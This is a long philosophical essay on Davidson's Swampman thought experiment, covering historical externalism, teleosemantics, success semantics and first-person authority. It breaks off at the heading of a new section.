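In its first minute, Swampman stands in the swamp with no house in sight. It would say "house" if one appeared, as Davidson would have. But no house has ever caused it to say anything, and it has never spoken with anyone, so on Davidson's account the sound would mean nothing. Swampman is ready to make the sound only because of how the lightning happened to arrange its molecules.

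After a week, Swampman has slept in Davidson's house, walked past many others and said "house" to friends who were looking at the same buildings. Houses have caused it to use the word, and other people have reacted both to the houses and to what it said about them. Its words for other things it has encountered, such as doors and rain, have acquired connections with those things too. Davidson could reasonably say that Swampman has begun to mean house by "house". In *Externalisms*, he allows that a child may often need to hear a word only once, provided that someone is showing the child a suitable thing at the time, so a week of conversation seems more than enough.

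But a child acquires the readiness to say "house" by seeing houses and hearing the word. Swampman had that disposition before it saw any houses, and seeing them during the week merely triggered it. In "Knowing One's Own Mind", Davidson says that the dispositions that matter for interpretation are those that our dealings with things have set up. He does not discuss whether using a ready-made disposition can substitute for learning. On his principles, the week could still affect what Swampman's words mean. If the lightning had struck on Twin Earth, an exactly similar creature would have spent the week drinking twater, and its word "water" would have started to mean twater.

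After some years, this difference between Swampman and a child matters much less. Swampman has seen thousands of houses, learned names for new kinds and dropped some of its old habits of speech. Its readiness to use the word "house" now depends a good deal on houses it has seen. It can remember moving into Davidson's house, and it seems to remember the house where Davidson grew up. On Davidson's view, it had no false beliefs about its childhood in its first minute because it had no beliefs. Once its thoughts have content, it presumably has false beliefs about a childhood that never happened.

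Davidson's footnote sets no threshold for this change. In "Turing's Test", he says it is unclear exactly what kind of history different kinds of thinking require, and that it makes most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as in a developing child. In "The Emergence of Thought", he says we can describe mindless things and creatures with beliefs, but have no vocabulary for what lies between them. He suspects that it may be impossible to devise one.

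The lack of a precise moment when Swampman begins to have beliefs is not an objection in itself, since a child has no such moment either. But a child visibly changes as it learns to think, progressing from babbling to a few words and then to arguing. Swampman talks as fluently on its first day as on its hundredth, so an observer would see no sign that it had begun to mean what it said.

Davidson's footnote about Swampman mentions artificial objects as well as accidental ones, and in *Turing's Test* he sets out what an artificial object would need in order to think. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a computer by seeing whether an interrogator who exchanged typed messages with it could tell it from a person. Davidson objects that the messages show nothing about how the computer's words are connected with things, because a programmer may have made the connections and given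 the computer only rules for combining words. He would let the interrogator see the object and watch it respond to things they both perceive. The object could be made of silicon, but it would have to resemble a person in important physical ways and have a suitable history. Its programmer's knowledge of dogs might not count as its own. In a companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson retells the lightning story with a rotten log and says that the creature has no thoughts because it lacks a history, and that its accidental origin is irrelevant.

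### Could a radical interpreter understand Swampman?

Lepore and Ludwig object in their 2005 book on Davidson that if nothing observable changes when Swampman starts to think, Davidson's verdict seems to conflict with his own account of interpretation. According to *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking*, they distinguish synchronic externalism, on which content depends on a thinker's present surroundings and her dispositions to respond to them, from diachronic externalism, on which it also depends on her past. Davidson seems to hold the synchronic view when he writes about radical interpretation and the diachronic view when he writes about Swampman.

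On the synchronic view, any interpretation that fits Davidson's words will fit Swampman's too. If a fully informed interpreter could discover everything there is to meaning, Swampman means by its words what Davidson meant by his.

Ludwig supports this conclusion in *Triangulation Triangulated*, where he says that to have a concept is to be disposed to use it in the right circumstances. People acquire their basic concepts by meeting things to which those concepts apply, but what matters is the state they end up in, however they got there. An interpreter who knew all of a creature's dispositions and its surroundings could already interpret it. Davidson sometimes wrote as if he agreed. In "The Second Person", he calls a speaker's dispositions "real features of brains and muscles" and adds that to the extent we are right about what is in someone's head, we are right about which language she speaks.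 This bears on Swampman because it has the same things in its head as Davidson had in his.

Lepore and Ludwig argue that if Davidson adds a suitable past to his conditions for having thoughts, he needs a separate justification for it. Radical interpreters assume that speakers are broadly rational because a creature must be broadly rational to act for reasons. It is much less clear that a creature must have a past to act for reasons. If Davidson adds the requirement anyway, the radical interpreter's standpoint is no longer basic. Lepore and Ludwig think he should give up historical externalism instead.

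Davidson's essay on Turing suggests a better reply. When we meet someone who calls dogs "dogs", we take it for granted that she learned the word from dogs, so what we see her do now is evidence about her past. Davidson says that we cannot assume this about a computer, and would have to watch it long enough to see it acquire some history. An interpreter who met Swampman on its first day would naturally make the usual assumption, and it would be false. Her interpretation might fit every sound Swampman made, but she would still be wrong to think it meant anything by them. This reply makes Davidson's position consistent, but it requires the interpreter to be right about the past, and Lepore and Ludwig think he has not justified that requirement.

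In practice, an interpreter who didn't know Swampman's language would have to observe it for weeks, and by then it would have a past. But her theory would fit her notes from the first day as well as those from later days. Davidson would have to say that the sounds she recorded on the first day were meaningless and that her theory fit them only by luck.

In *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning*, Goldberg (2012) argues that the conflict is deeper than Lepore and Ludwig realise. He calls an account of meaning response-dependent if it links what words mean, as a matter of principle, to the responses that a suitable subject could have, or did have, to those words. He thinks Davidson holds two incompatible accounts of this kind. The difference between "could" and "did" is crucial to Swampman. In its first minute, a suitable interpreter could respond to its words just as she would have responded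 to Davidson's, but nobody has yet responded to them.

Goldberg thinks he can resolve the conflict. In *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking*, he suggests that Swampman is an "epistemic zombie", a creature that cannot know what it means by its words. This points to a compromise in which Swampman's present dispositions might give its words meaning, but its lack of a past would prevent it from knowing what they mean. Davidson could then keep radical interpretation unchanged, but he would have to withdraw his claim that Swampman means nothing. He would also have to accept that a fluent speaker could fail to know what any of her words mean, which he would find hard to reconcile with first-person authority.

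Verheggen sees no break between Davidson's work on radical interpretation and his later work on triangulation. She argues that an interpreter who only watched a speaker could not tell whether a word applied to a rabbit or to its speed. The interpreter would have to talk with the speaker, and could not have settled what her own words applied to without talking with other people. So radical interpretation already involves triangulation, and a creature can be interpretable without having a language. Verheggen's example is Swampman, which is clearly interpretable but, according to Davidson, has no language. If she is right, Lepore and Ludwig cannot conclude that Swampman means something just because an interpreter could make sense of it.

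Verheggen's reading gives a better explanation of why a speaker needs other people than of why she needs a past with them. Suppose that on its first evening Swampman disagrees with a friend about whether a converted barn is a house, and they walk round the back to settle it. On Verheggen's view, speakers need exchanges like this to fix what their words apply to. If Swampman means something by "house" when the argument starts, it did not need a past to mean it. If it means nothing, it is not really disagreeing with anyone, and it is hard to see why the hundredth such exchange should give the word a meaning when the first did not. Verheggen accepts that nobody can explain how a speaker first acquires language without assuming that words already have meaning.

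## Rival accounts of whether swampman has beliefs

Philosophers who reject Davidson's account of language still have to decide what to say about Swampman, because any theory of what gives beliefs their content applies to it. A new Swampman has no beliefs if content depends on the past, but it may have thousands if content depends only on how a brain is organised and what surrounds it. In January 1996 the journal *Mind & Language* published a symposium on the case, and the contributors disagreed about whether Swampman has beliefs and whether the answer matters.

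No theory can give Swampman every thought that Davidson would have had. Ludwig points out in *Duplicating Thoughts* (1996) that the thought "I am getting wet" is about Davidson when Davidson thinks it and about Swampman when Swampman does. Even internalists have to make an exception for thoughts like these, so the dispute is about Swampman's other thoughts.

### What hearts are for

Many supporters of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on biological function, agree with Davidson that Swampman has no beliefs, but for a different reason. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping, not for thumping. A heart that stops pumping still has this function, which is why a doctor can say something is wrong with it.

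Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagines having a heart attack just as an exact duplicate of him forms by accident, with the same clot blocking the same artery. Something is wrong with Lalor's heart, but according to teleosemantics nothing is wrong with the duplicate's, because there is nothing it is supposed to do. We naturally judge the duplicate's heart by human standards because it looks like a human heart. Lalor asks why we shouldn't judge it instead by the standards of Klingons, the aliens in *Star Trek*, and say that the artery is fine and the rest of the heart is faulty. A teleosemanticist can admit that the duplicate will soon die and deny only that its heart has failed to perform its function.

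In the symposium, Fred Dretske made the same kind of point with the example of a whirlwind that assembles an exact copy of his Toyota. Nobody designed the copy, so its parts have no functions that they could fail to perform either.

Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, uses the example of a frog to explain how content depends on function. When an insect flies past, part of the frog's brain sends a signal, and the frog shoots out its tongue in a certain direction. The function of the tongue-snapping system is to catch insects, so the signal's content is the condition under which snapping in that direction will catch one, namely that an insect is there. If a drifting seed sets off the signal, the signal is false, and the frog snaps but catches no insect. Papineau applies the same idea to people. The function of conscious planning is to satisfy desires, and a belief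 is true in the conditions under which acting on it would satisfy them.

Natural selection never shaped Swampman's brain, so on this theory the brain has no functions, and nothing Swampman does counts as a mistake. As Lalor sets out the resulting argument, content requires standards of correctness, and no standards apply to a thing without a history, so Swampman's states have no content. Most of Davidson's opponents accept that content requires such standards, but look for ones that do not depend on history.

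Davidson traced such standards to learning and to other people, so he could allow Swampman to acquire thoughts in time. Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander disagree, because they think learning depends on basic perceptual abilities that only evolution can supply. In Neander's terms, as Lalor reports them, Swampman could at best "replica-learn" and acquire "replica-beliefs", so even after forty years in libraries it would not believe anything it had read.

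Lalor thinks any children Swampman had might have a better claim to thoughts. They would exist partly because their parents' brain states happened to match the world well enough to keep the parents alive, which is a crude form of natural selection. But he still objects to denying thoughts to even one generation.

### Accidental lookalikes

Most people who hear the story feel that a creature that can discuss the weather and ask the way home must have beliefs. Lalor explains this feeling with the saying that if something looks, walks and quacks like a duck, it is a duck. The rule is good because it is very improbable that a non-duck would do all three. But something just as improbable happens in Davidson's story, so we cannot rely on the rule there.

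Neander's contribution to the symposium, "Swampman Meets Swampcow", describes an accidental duplicate of a cow. Biologists classify animals by descent, so a swampcow is not a cow, even though a farmer could milk it. By the same standard, Swampman is not a human being. According to Millikan, Neander objected that philosophers should not interfere with biologists' definition of a species. If a swampcow is not a cow, it seems less strange that Swampman would have no beliefs.

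Millikan wanted a better reason than biologists' usage, because otherwise the dispute might be merely verbal. She recalls William James's story of campers who argued over whether a man who circled a tree had gone round a squirrel that kept moving to face him. He had in one sense and not in another, and there was nothing more to find out. If "belief" is ambiguous in the same way, philosophers can call Swampman a believer or not as they please.

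Millikan argues that more is at stake by introducing "real kinds", groups whose members resemble one another "not accidentally but for good reason", so that we can learn about most of them by studying a few. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs inherit copied genes and natural selection weeds out most harmful changes. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, because they have the same inner structure. A scientist could examine Swampman and discover that Davidson was tall, spoke French with an accent and could be persuaded to play the piano.

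Davidson therefore belongs to one real kind with Swampman and to another with the rest of humanity. But Millikan denies that the rest of us belong to any real kind with Swampman, except the kind that includes every physical object. We can soundly infer that Swampman probably has a salivation reflex, because human beings generally have one and so Davidson probably did too. But this inference relies on Swampman's resemblance to Davidson, and nothing causally connects Swampman with human beings in general. We also cannot easily widen the group to include all possible swamp people, because lightning could in principle produce anything, and a continuous series of possible objects runs from any swamp person to a starfish or the Eiffel Tower. Millikan concludes that human psychology does not cover Swampman, and that he does not have beliefs, which are among the things human psychology studies.

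The philosopher Nicholas Shea, who is sympathetic to much of teleosemantics, thinks this argument only postpones the question. If psychologists applied their theories to Swampman, their predictions would come true. This suggests that the predictions work because of something human beings now have in common, whatever their history, and an exact duplicate would have it too. There could be a kind based on this common feature as well as the historical kind.

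Millikan considers defining belief by what it does, regardless of its history. She objects that very different mechanisms could do the same things, so we could infer little about a thing that met the definition beyond what the definition already states. This is a fair objection to grouping Swampman with every conceivable thinking machine, but Swampman has human mechanisms. If psychologists discovered that people forget a list of names faster when they are tired, they would correctly expect Swampman to do the same.

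### Can a theory of belief overrule intuition?

Papineau defended the view that Swampman has no beliefs by comparing theories of belief with scientific discoveries. People recognise water by its look and taste, and chemists discovered that it is H2O. Similarly, people recognise beliefs by their usual causes and their effects on behaviour, and teleosemanticists think they have discovered that these states have a certain kind of history. In his contribution to the symposium, Papineau argued that a sufficiently powerful theory could justify rejecting the intuition that Swampman has beliefs, much as zoology justified rejecting the view that whales are fish.

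Papineau later changed his mind. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, he calls his earlier defence "insufficiently nuanced" and says that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, made him reconsider it. Sundt-Ohlsen asked whether it would be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. Sundt-Ohlsen replied that most people think cows and pigs are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing people is clearly wrong because they also have plans, projects and relationships, and a creature without beliefs and desires has none of these.

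David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had raised a similar difficulty with a medical example, which Papineau simplifies. Surgeons plan to use a silicon implant to restore a patient's lost ability to form certain beliefs. By a fluke, a perfect copy of the implant forms in the laboratory overnight, and they put in the copy instead. The patient recovers completely. It would be absurd for her to complain that her implant had the wrong history.

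Papineau now answers both examples by distinguishing the role that beliefs play in our lives from the states that play it. He thinks that states with a history of selection play this role in the actual world, but that we care about the role itself. If something else played it in an imaginary world, we would care about that instead. Similarly, someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would accept a drink of XYZ, but this does not count against the theory that water is H2O. Teleosemantics would be false if the world were full of real swamp people, but imaginary ones are no objection to it.

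Papineau's defence of teleosemantics lets teleosemanticists accept that Swampman has beliefs. He says that whether Swampman has them depends on whether the word "belief", when we use it to describe imaginary situations, refers to the states that play the belief role in our world or to whatever states play that role in the imaginary situation. He thinks this is a question about English, with little bearing on science. His defence therefore does not help Davidson, who wanted to know what thought requires and not only what it happens to depend on in creatures like us.

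Dismissing Swampman as fictitious may not be enough to answer the objection to teleosemantics. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that critics can rebuild the objection using real organisms. One possible case is an animal born with a mutation that improves its eyesight. The new mechanism works from the first day, but natural selection has not yet favoured it. A teleosemanticist could reply that older mechanisms in the animal's brain, which do have functions, give the new signals their content, but she would have to show this case by case.

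Peter Schulte objected to comparing beliefs with water. Nobody thinks that being the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth is what makes something water. We identify water with H2O because its chemical structure explains how it behaves. A belief's history does not explain the belief's current behaviour in this way. Its present physical structure does, and Swampman's states have the same structure.

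In his 2022 paper, Papineau replies that Schulte asks the wrong thing of an explanation. A kind is natural because many features regularly occur together in its members, and its nature is whatever explains why they do. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, large mouths or beaks, and the ability to swoop. Natural selection gave each group these features separately, because animals that catch insects in flight need them. The groups did not inherit them from a common ancestor that hunted in the air.

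Papineau thinks that systems of representation are a kind of this sort. A monkey can recognise a leopard from different angles and in different light. Its visual system first works out edges and distances, then uses them to work out shapes, and the monkey adjusts its responses as it learns. Many kinds of animals share features like these, although sophisticated eyes alone have evolved separately dozens of times. They share them because natural selection repeatedly favoured animals that could fit their behaviour to their circumstances. Papineau concludes that this history of selection is the essence of representation.

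Papineau's account explains why the features of representation occur together in nature, but Swampman has all of them. Papineau accepts that nothing could be an aerial insectivore unless natural selection had shaped it. Yet if lightning produced a copy of a bat, and the copy spent its evenings catching moths, most of us would say that it was an animal that ate insects in flight. Similarly, it is hard to see why a creature that got the features of representation by luck should not represent anything.

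### The argument from explaining behaviour

Louise Antony called her contribution to the 1996 symposium "Equal Rights for Swamp-persons", and Joseph Levine wrote about a duplicate of himself in "SwampJoe: Mind or Simulation?". The main argument that Swampman has beliefs starts from how we explain people's actions. Suppose Davidson had gone to the fridge because he wanted some cheese and believed there was some inside. Swampman, with its brain in the same state, goes to the same fridge and opens the door, and the same brain events cause its movements. If a belief explains what Davidson did, it seems that a belief should also explain what Swampman does.

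A critic of Davidson can take the argument further. If Swampman's brain can get it to the fridge without a belief, then Davidson's brain could have gotten him there without one too, and his belief would have made no difference to what he did. So denying that Swampman has beliefs seems to imply that no one else's beliefs affect what they do.

Functionalists avoid this problem by holding that a belief is a state with certain typical causes and effects. Success semantics, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, adds an account of what the belief is about. As Papineau describes it, a belief is true when the actions it leads to would satisfy the believer's desires, and the outcome that satisfies a desire is the one that it typically brings about and that makes it go away. None of this depends on the past. Swampman's state makes it open the fridge, which will satisfy its desire only if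 there is cheese inside. So Swampman believes that there is cheese in the fridge, and this belief is false if a guest has eaten the cheese.

This answers Lalor's two-premise argument by providing a standard of correctness that does not depend on history. Papineau, who defends the historical view, concedes that such theories explain present behaviour as well as his own does. He also finds it odd to deny that Swampman could represent the wetness of the water around its feet or the attractions of a dry bank.

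Swampman might still have fewer thoughts than Davidson. Ludwig observes that we often pick out people with descriptions like "the man I met last Friday in my office". Swampman met nobody last Friday, so most of the names it used would probably refer to no one. Levine suggests that a creature like Swampman could lack the concept of water but have a concept of watery stuff. According to Lalor, Levine argues that people who try to imagine water that isn't H2O really imagine some other watery stuff, so it must be possible to think about watery stuff without thinking about water. Lalor replies that we can do this only because we can already refer to something real, such as water, hydrogen or clear liquids. But Lalor's reply assumes that Swampman cannot refer to clear liquids without having encountered any, and Levine has no reason to grant that.

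Historical externalists can answer the argument from explaining behaviour by saying that we use beliefs to explain something other than bodily movements. Nerve signals explain why Davidson's arm moved, and why Swampman's arm moves in the same way. We mention beliefs to explain such things as why Davidson went home. Swampman does not go home, because it has never lived anywhere. This reply works well for returning home and greeting old friends, but not for opening a fridge, which Swampman undoubtedly does.

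Historical accounts have a better answer to the charge that they leave beliefs with no role in explaining behaviour. A vending machine accepts a coin because of its size, weight and metal, and it would accept a perfect forgery for the same reasons. But the forgery isn't money, and being money matters because it explains why people carry coins and why engineers built the machine to accept things of that shape. Dretske held that the content of a belief similarly explains why the brain is wired so that one event in it leads to another. Davidson's brain linked the sight of a fridge with reaching for the handle because fridges had contained food when he opened them before, while Swampman's brain has the same link by luck.

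Dretske's answer is consistent, but it does not fit ordinary explanations of behavior very well. When someone says that a woman took her umbrella because she thought it was raining, the speaker seems to mean that the thought made her take it on that occasion, not that past rain explains how her brain came to be wired.

### Which things are Swampman's thoughts about?

Millikan, on the historical side, also argues against theories based on dispositions. If Swampman's thoughts are about whatever in its surroundings it is disposed to respond to, she says, there is no principled way to determine what those things are. We cannot go by what Swampman actually responds to, because it will make mistakes. It may greet a woman in the garden as Davidson's wife when she is really the wife's sister, Elise, and never find out. It may also have a thought about molybdenum that it never uses.

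So we have to consider how Swampman would respond in situations that do not arise, and choose which situations to consider. If Davidson's friend has a double in Australia, Swampman would greet the double just as warmly if they met. It would mistake a mechanical rabbit for a real one at Disneyland, and it could tell many more things apart if we gave it an electron microscope. Considering only normal conditions would not exclude Disneyland, where conditions are normal for human beings, who can breathe the air and see by the light. Conditions can also be normal for a particular person's skill at telling things apart. Millikan can tell beeches from elms at some distance in reasonable light because she learned to do it in those conditions. Swampman has not learned anything, so no conditions are normal for it in this sense.

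Millikan concludes that dispositions without a history place no limits on what a thought refers to. Her examples show that a theorist who relies on dispositions needs an account of normal conditions. But they suggest that what Swampman's thoughts refer to would be unclear only in borderline cases. Even if nothing settles whether Swampman is thinking only of rabbits or also of good mechanical imitations, for example, it is not thinking of umbrellas.

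Jerry Fodor held that an organism's relations to things in the actual world and in similar possible worlds are enough to give its thoughts content. Lalor argues that they are not always enough, and imagines Swampman appearing in a city where two communities divide up the colours differently. Swampman is inclined to use "red" as one community does and "green" as the other does, and is unsure where blue begins. Lalor thinks nothing settles whether Swampman is using these words correctly until it joins one of the communities. Someone who, like Burge, thinks that content depends partly on other people's usage could accept this and still hold that Swampman has thoughts before it joins either.

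Ludwig thinks philosophers on both sides are trying to settle whether Swampman has thoughts when they cannot. He says our intuitions about the question are "remarkably silent". He also questions the importance of learning. If learning a word means consciously working out its meaning, we have not learned most of the words we know. If it means only that some causal process gave us the right dispositions, Swampman meets that condition too, since the lightning gave it the same ones. Ludwig concludes that Swampman could have thoughts, and that whether it would have them is an empirical question. But it is hard to see what observation could answer it. Scientists would get the same results from Swampman's brain and behaviour as from Davidson's, and they already disagree about what such results would show.

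### Partial content and delayed content

A philosopher who believes in narrow content can say that Swampman shares Davidson's narrow content from the start and lacks only ordinary content. This seems to solve the problem of explaining behaviour, because the same narrow content would lead both of them to go to the fridge.

However, Swampman makes it harder to say what narrow content is. Fodor proposed that it is a rule that turns a thinker's circumstances into an ordinary thought. If Swampman's present location is enough for the rule to apply, Swampman has an ordinary thought about water at once, despite having no past. If the rule requires a past, it yields nothing for Swampman, and it is unclear why we should then call the rule a thought.

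Shea argues that Swampman would have beliefs only after a delay. We need to describe a creature's inner states as correct or incorrect only when there are successes and failures to explain, and there are none when Swampman first appears. Shea illustrates this with a simple device that moves along a line to a certain point and stops there. If someone pushes it off course, it makes its way back. Suppose an earthquake in a workshop assembles such a device by chance, and a random jolt then changes its settings so that it heads for a different point. We could say that it now goes to the wrong place or that it has a new destination, and nothing about the device makes one description better than the other.

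If, however, the first point has a power supply and the device has already recharged there, the device is still running partly because it reached that point, so it counts as a failure when the jolt sends it elsewhere. Shea thinks that standards of success and failure can come from natural selection, learning from feedback, behaviour that helps a creature survive, or deliberate design. Swampman would therefore begin to acquire states with content soon after it started to interact with its surroundings, without needing ancestors.

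Shea responds to those who think that Swampman could make a mistake in its first second with an example of two monkeys that have formed by accident. One reaches for grapes and gets them, while the other always reaches fifteen degrees to the right of them. Saying at once that the second monkey misses assumes that it was aiming at the grapes. After both have been reaching for a while, only the first monkey's way of reaching has fed it, and Shea can then say that the first monkey is getting it right.

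Shea's theory deals with fairly simple states, such as those that guide a reaching arm. He sets aside conscious beliefs and beliefs that people defend with reasons, so his theory does not explain when Swampman would begin to have opinions about radical interpretation. Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that Shea's answer could also allow trained machine-learning models to have states with content, even though they did not evolve.

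Lalor thinks the delay before Swampman's states are about anything could last only a moment. He imagines raising a hand to shoo away a fly while his duplicate, which has just appeared in a swamp, does the same. If there is no fly in the swamp, the duplicate soon stops. If there is one, the duplicate follows it with its eyes and keeps waving, because what it sees reinforces what it is doing. By then, Lalor says, its states are about the fly. It acquires other contents one at a time, for instance by hearing a politician's name or asking a passer-by where to find a beech tree. He compares the duplicate to someone who rides a bicycle perfectly on her first try, and who is certainly riding even though she has hardly any history of learning.

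Davidson left it open whether Swampman's ready-made habit of saying "house" could come to mean anything. On Shea's and Lalor's accounts it could, because experience only has to help keep a disposition in place, not create it. This is more convincing over a year than over a few seconds. If Swampman had kept getting lost whenever it acted on what people told it about houses, it would eventually have changed how it used the word. But the structures in the duplicate's brain would have survived its first few seconds whether or not there was a fly, so the feedback can hardly explain their survival.

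The table gives the verdict on Swampman that follows from each position.

| Position | What fixes content | At the first moment | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Past dealings with things and with other speakers | No thoughts | Probably some thoughts |
| Millikan and Neander | Functions that come from natural selection, together with personal history | No beliefs | No beliefs |
| Shea, on simple states only | Functions that come from selection, learning, survival or design | No settled content | Content |
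| Lalor | Feedback from particular things | No content | Many contentful states |
| Functionalism and success semantics | Present causes and effects, and the conditions in which actions succeed | Beliefs | Beliefs |
| Narrow content combined with historical externalism | Present brain structure for narrow content, the past for ordinary content | Narrow content only | Both |

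## How Davidson reconciles external content with first-person authority

Davidson thinks an ordinary belief is a state of the believer's body, and in that sense inner, even though we identify it partly by its causes outside the body. The philosophers he discusses in "Knowing One's Own Mind" assumed that no inner state could be identified this way. Searle held that ordinary beliefs are inner and denied that outside causes help to identify them. Putnam accepted that outside causes do help, and looked for narrow states to count as inner instead. If Davidson is right, a person can speak with authority about a belief even when others identify it by facts she does not know.

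### Two assumptions

Davidson traces the puzzle about self-knowledge to two assumptions that he thinks philosophers had hardly questioned:

1. If we identify a thought by its relation to something outside the head, the thought is not wholly in the head.
2. If a thought is not wholly in the head, the mind cannot "grasp" it in the way that first-person authority requires.

Together, these assumptions imply that a woman who thinks there is water in her glass has no authority about that thought, because we identify it partly by its relation to water. Rejecting the first assumption is enough to block this conclusion, but Davidson also attacks the idea of grasping thoughts.

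He also asks what the woman on Earth and her twin are supposed not to know. If we ask the woman what she means by "water", she will say that she means water. Her twin will give the same answer, and it will also be right, because when she says "water" she means twater. Each would also answer correctly if we asked what she believes about the glass, so it is hard to find anything that either woman has got wrong about her own mind.

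### Sunburn

A man's skin is sunburned only if the sun burned it, so calling it sunburned implies something about the sun. A lamp could put someone else's skin in exactly the same condition, but that skin would not be sunburned. It would still be a mistake to argue that a sunburn cannot be on the skin because we identify it by its relation to the sun. Davidson thinks it would be just as bad to argue that a belief cannot be in the head because we identify it by its relation to water.

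Davidson thinks the mistake is to confuse a thing with a description of it. His paternal grandfather could have existed even if Davidson never had, but nobody could then have correctly described him as Davidson's paternal grandfather. Woodfield had argued that a thought about an external object cannot be a brain state, because no brain state presupposes that any such object exists. Davidson replies that states and events presuppose nothing in themselves, though some descriptions of them carry presuppositions. Describing an event as the thought that this glass contains water presupposes that the glass exists, but a physiologist could describe the same event without mentioning the glass.

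Leclerc objects that skin is not relational in the way thoughts are. A thought is about something, possibly something that does not exist, while a burn or a scar is not about anything. He also denies that everything here depends on description. If a woman sees an apple, there must be an apple in front of her. If there isn't one, she is hallucinating, however we describe her.

Both points are correct, but they do not damage the analogy. Whether the sun caused a burn also does not depend on anyone's description. Davidson needs the example only to show that a thing can be of a certain kind because of causes located elsewhere. To explain how a brain state comes to be about water, he relies instead on his account of how people learn words.

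### Token identity

The sunburn example also supports token identity, Davidson's older view that each particular mental event is some particular physical event. Type identity is the stronger claim that each kind of mental state, such as believing that there is water in the glass, is a kind of brain state. Externalism counts against type identity because Oscar1 and Oscar2 could have the same kind of brain state without sharing the belief.

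Davidson says that externalism "if anything" supports token identity. That seems too strong, because someone who thought that mental events were not physical at all could accept everything Putnam said about water. The sunburn example shows that externalism and token identity are compatible, which is all that Davidson's argument about self-knowledge needs.

Burge thought that external content did not fit well with the view that each thought is a brain event. He argued that a thought could not have been the same event with a different content. In his arthritis example, if the people around the patient had used "arthritis" more widely, the brain event that is supposed to be the patient's thought could still have occurred, but the patient's thought would have had a different content. Burge concluded that the thought and the brain event must be two events.

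Davidson accepts Burge's premise about thoughts and calls its denial absurd. He therefore has to deny that the same brain event would have occurred in the other community. A different but exactly similar event would have occurred, just as two neckties can be exactly similar without being the same necktie. He points out that the two brain events would differ in their causal histories.

This reply works only if a brain event could not have had a different history, and that is not obvious. A man's toothache this morning would presumably have been the same toothache if his neighbours had used some word differently. Davidson says Burge would need much stronger assumptions about which features of an event are essential to it, but Davidson's own reply seems to need some too. The Swampman story avoids this difficulty because it involves two bodies with two sets of brain events, so nobody has to decide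 whether a single event could have had different content.

Leclerc thinks that Swampman makes trouble for token identity all the same. He lists three claims that he says cannot all be true:

- Davidson's brain is the same as Swampman's.
- Davidson's mind is different from Swampman's.
- Token physicalism, "or mind-brain supervenience", is true.

Leclerc uses "supervenience" here to mean that two minds cannot differ unless the two brains differ. This contradicts the first two claims, but token identity is a weaker thesis and does not. Suppose that just before the lightning struck, one event in Davidson's brain was his thought that a storm was coming. A moment later an exactly similar event occurs in Swampman's brain, but according to Davidson it is not a thought. According to token identity, the thought and the event in Davidson's brain were one event. That would be false if his thought had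 been something over and above anything physical, but what happens in another brain does not settle whether it was.

A footprint, for example, is a hollow in the sand. If waves happen to wear an identical hollow further along the beach, that hollow is not a footprint, but this doesn't make the footprint anything more than a hollow with a certain cause.

Leclerc has some excuse for conflating the two theses. In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson said that two events could not be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect. He can keep this principle if an event's causes count among its physical respects, since Swampman's brain events have different causes from Davidson's. In "The Myth of the Subjective" (1988), he accepts that mental states do not depend on the person's physical state alone. Leclerc mentions a similar suggestion by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim that mental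 states might depend on the brain together with the relevant surroundings. To account for Swampman, we would have to add the past as well. Excluding the past on the grounds that only the present brain can matter would be internalism, which Davidson never accepted.

### The skin expert

Even if beliefs are in the head, it does not follow that people know what they believe. Davidson raises this difficulty himself, using the example of an expert in all the physical sciences who can examine a patch of skin but is not allowed to find out how it got that way. She could describe its condition completely and still be unable to tell whether it was sunburn. Perhaps we are in the same position with our own minds, able to tell what inner condition we are in but not whether it amounts to a thought about water or about twater.

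Doctors can't recognise sunburn just by looking at the skin, because only the sun can cause sunburn. They could get round this by using Davidson's invented word "sunnishburn" for skin in the same condition as sunburned skin, whatever caused it. An expert could recognise sunnishburn by looking. Narrow content is the same kind of invention. But nobody minds that sunburn can't be recognised by looking alone, whereas we do expect a woman to know that she believes there is water in her glass.

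Davidson replies that the comparison with the skin expert assumes that people find out what they think by looking at something. He traces this assumption to an old picture of the mind as a theatre, where the conscious self watches a show whose actors represent things in the outside world. Most philosophers had stopped believing in sense data, the private appearances that people were once supposed to see when they looked at a tomato. But Davidson thought that many of them still relied on the theatre picture, because they supposed that to believe something is to have a proposition, or a sentence in some language of the brain, before the mind.

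Davidson argues against such objects by supposing that having a thought consists in having an object before the mind, and that the identity of that object determines what the thought is. Unless the thinker knows everything about the object, in some sense she does not know which object it is, and so does not know what she is thinking. If the object is connected with water, she may not know of the connection. If it is not, she cannot learn anything about water from having it before her mind, and nobody else could ever discover that she had it there. The object would have to be exactly as it seems and seem exactly as it is, which is how Hume described impressions and ideas, and Davidson says that no such objects exist.

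Davidson accepts that people have beliefs, and that when we say what someone believes, we relate her to something. But that thing need not be in her mind. Davidson takes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine the suggestion that it can be one of our own sentences. An English speaker can use the sentence "The wolves are back" to report what a Basque shepherd believes, although the shepherd has never heard the sentence and would not understand it. In much the same way, we use numbers to say what a parcel weighs, although the numbers are not in the parcel.

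A defender of mental objects could reply that Davidson asks too much. A man can know which coat on the rack is his without knowing where the wool came from, so perhaps a thinker can know which thought she is having without knowing everything about its object. Davidson says that philosophers have failed to find a relation that holds, in every context, exactly when someone knows which object a thing is. They may have failed because what counts as knowing which coat is yours depends on why someone is asking. If so, the same could be true of thoughts, and the defender could keep both mental objects and a modest kind of self-knowledge.

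Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it only removes a reason to think that people do not know their own thoughts, and does not explain why they often do know them.

### "Wagner died happy"

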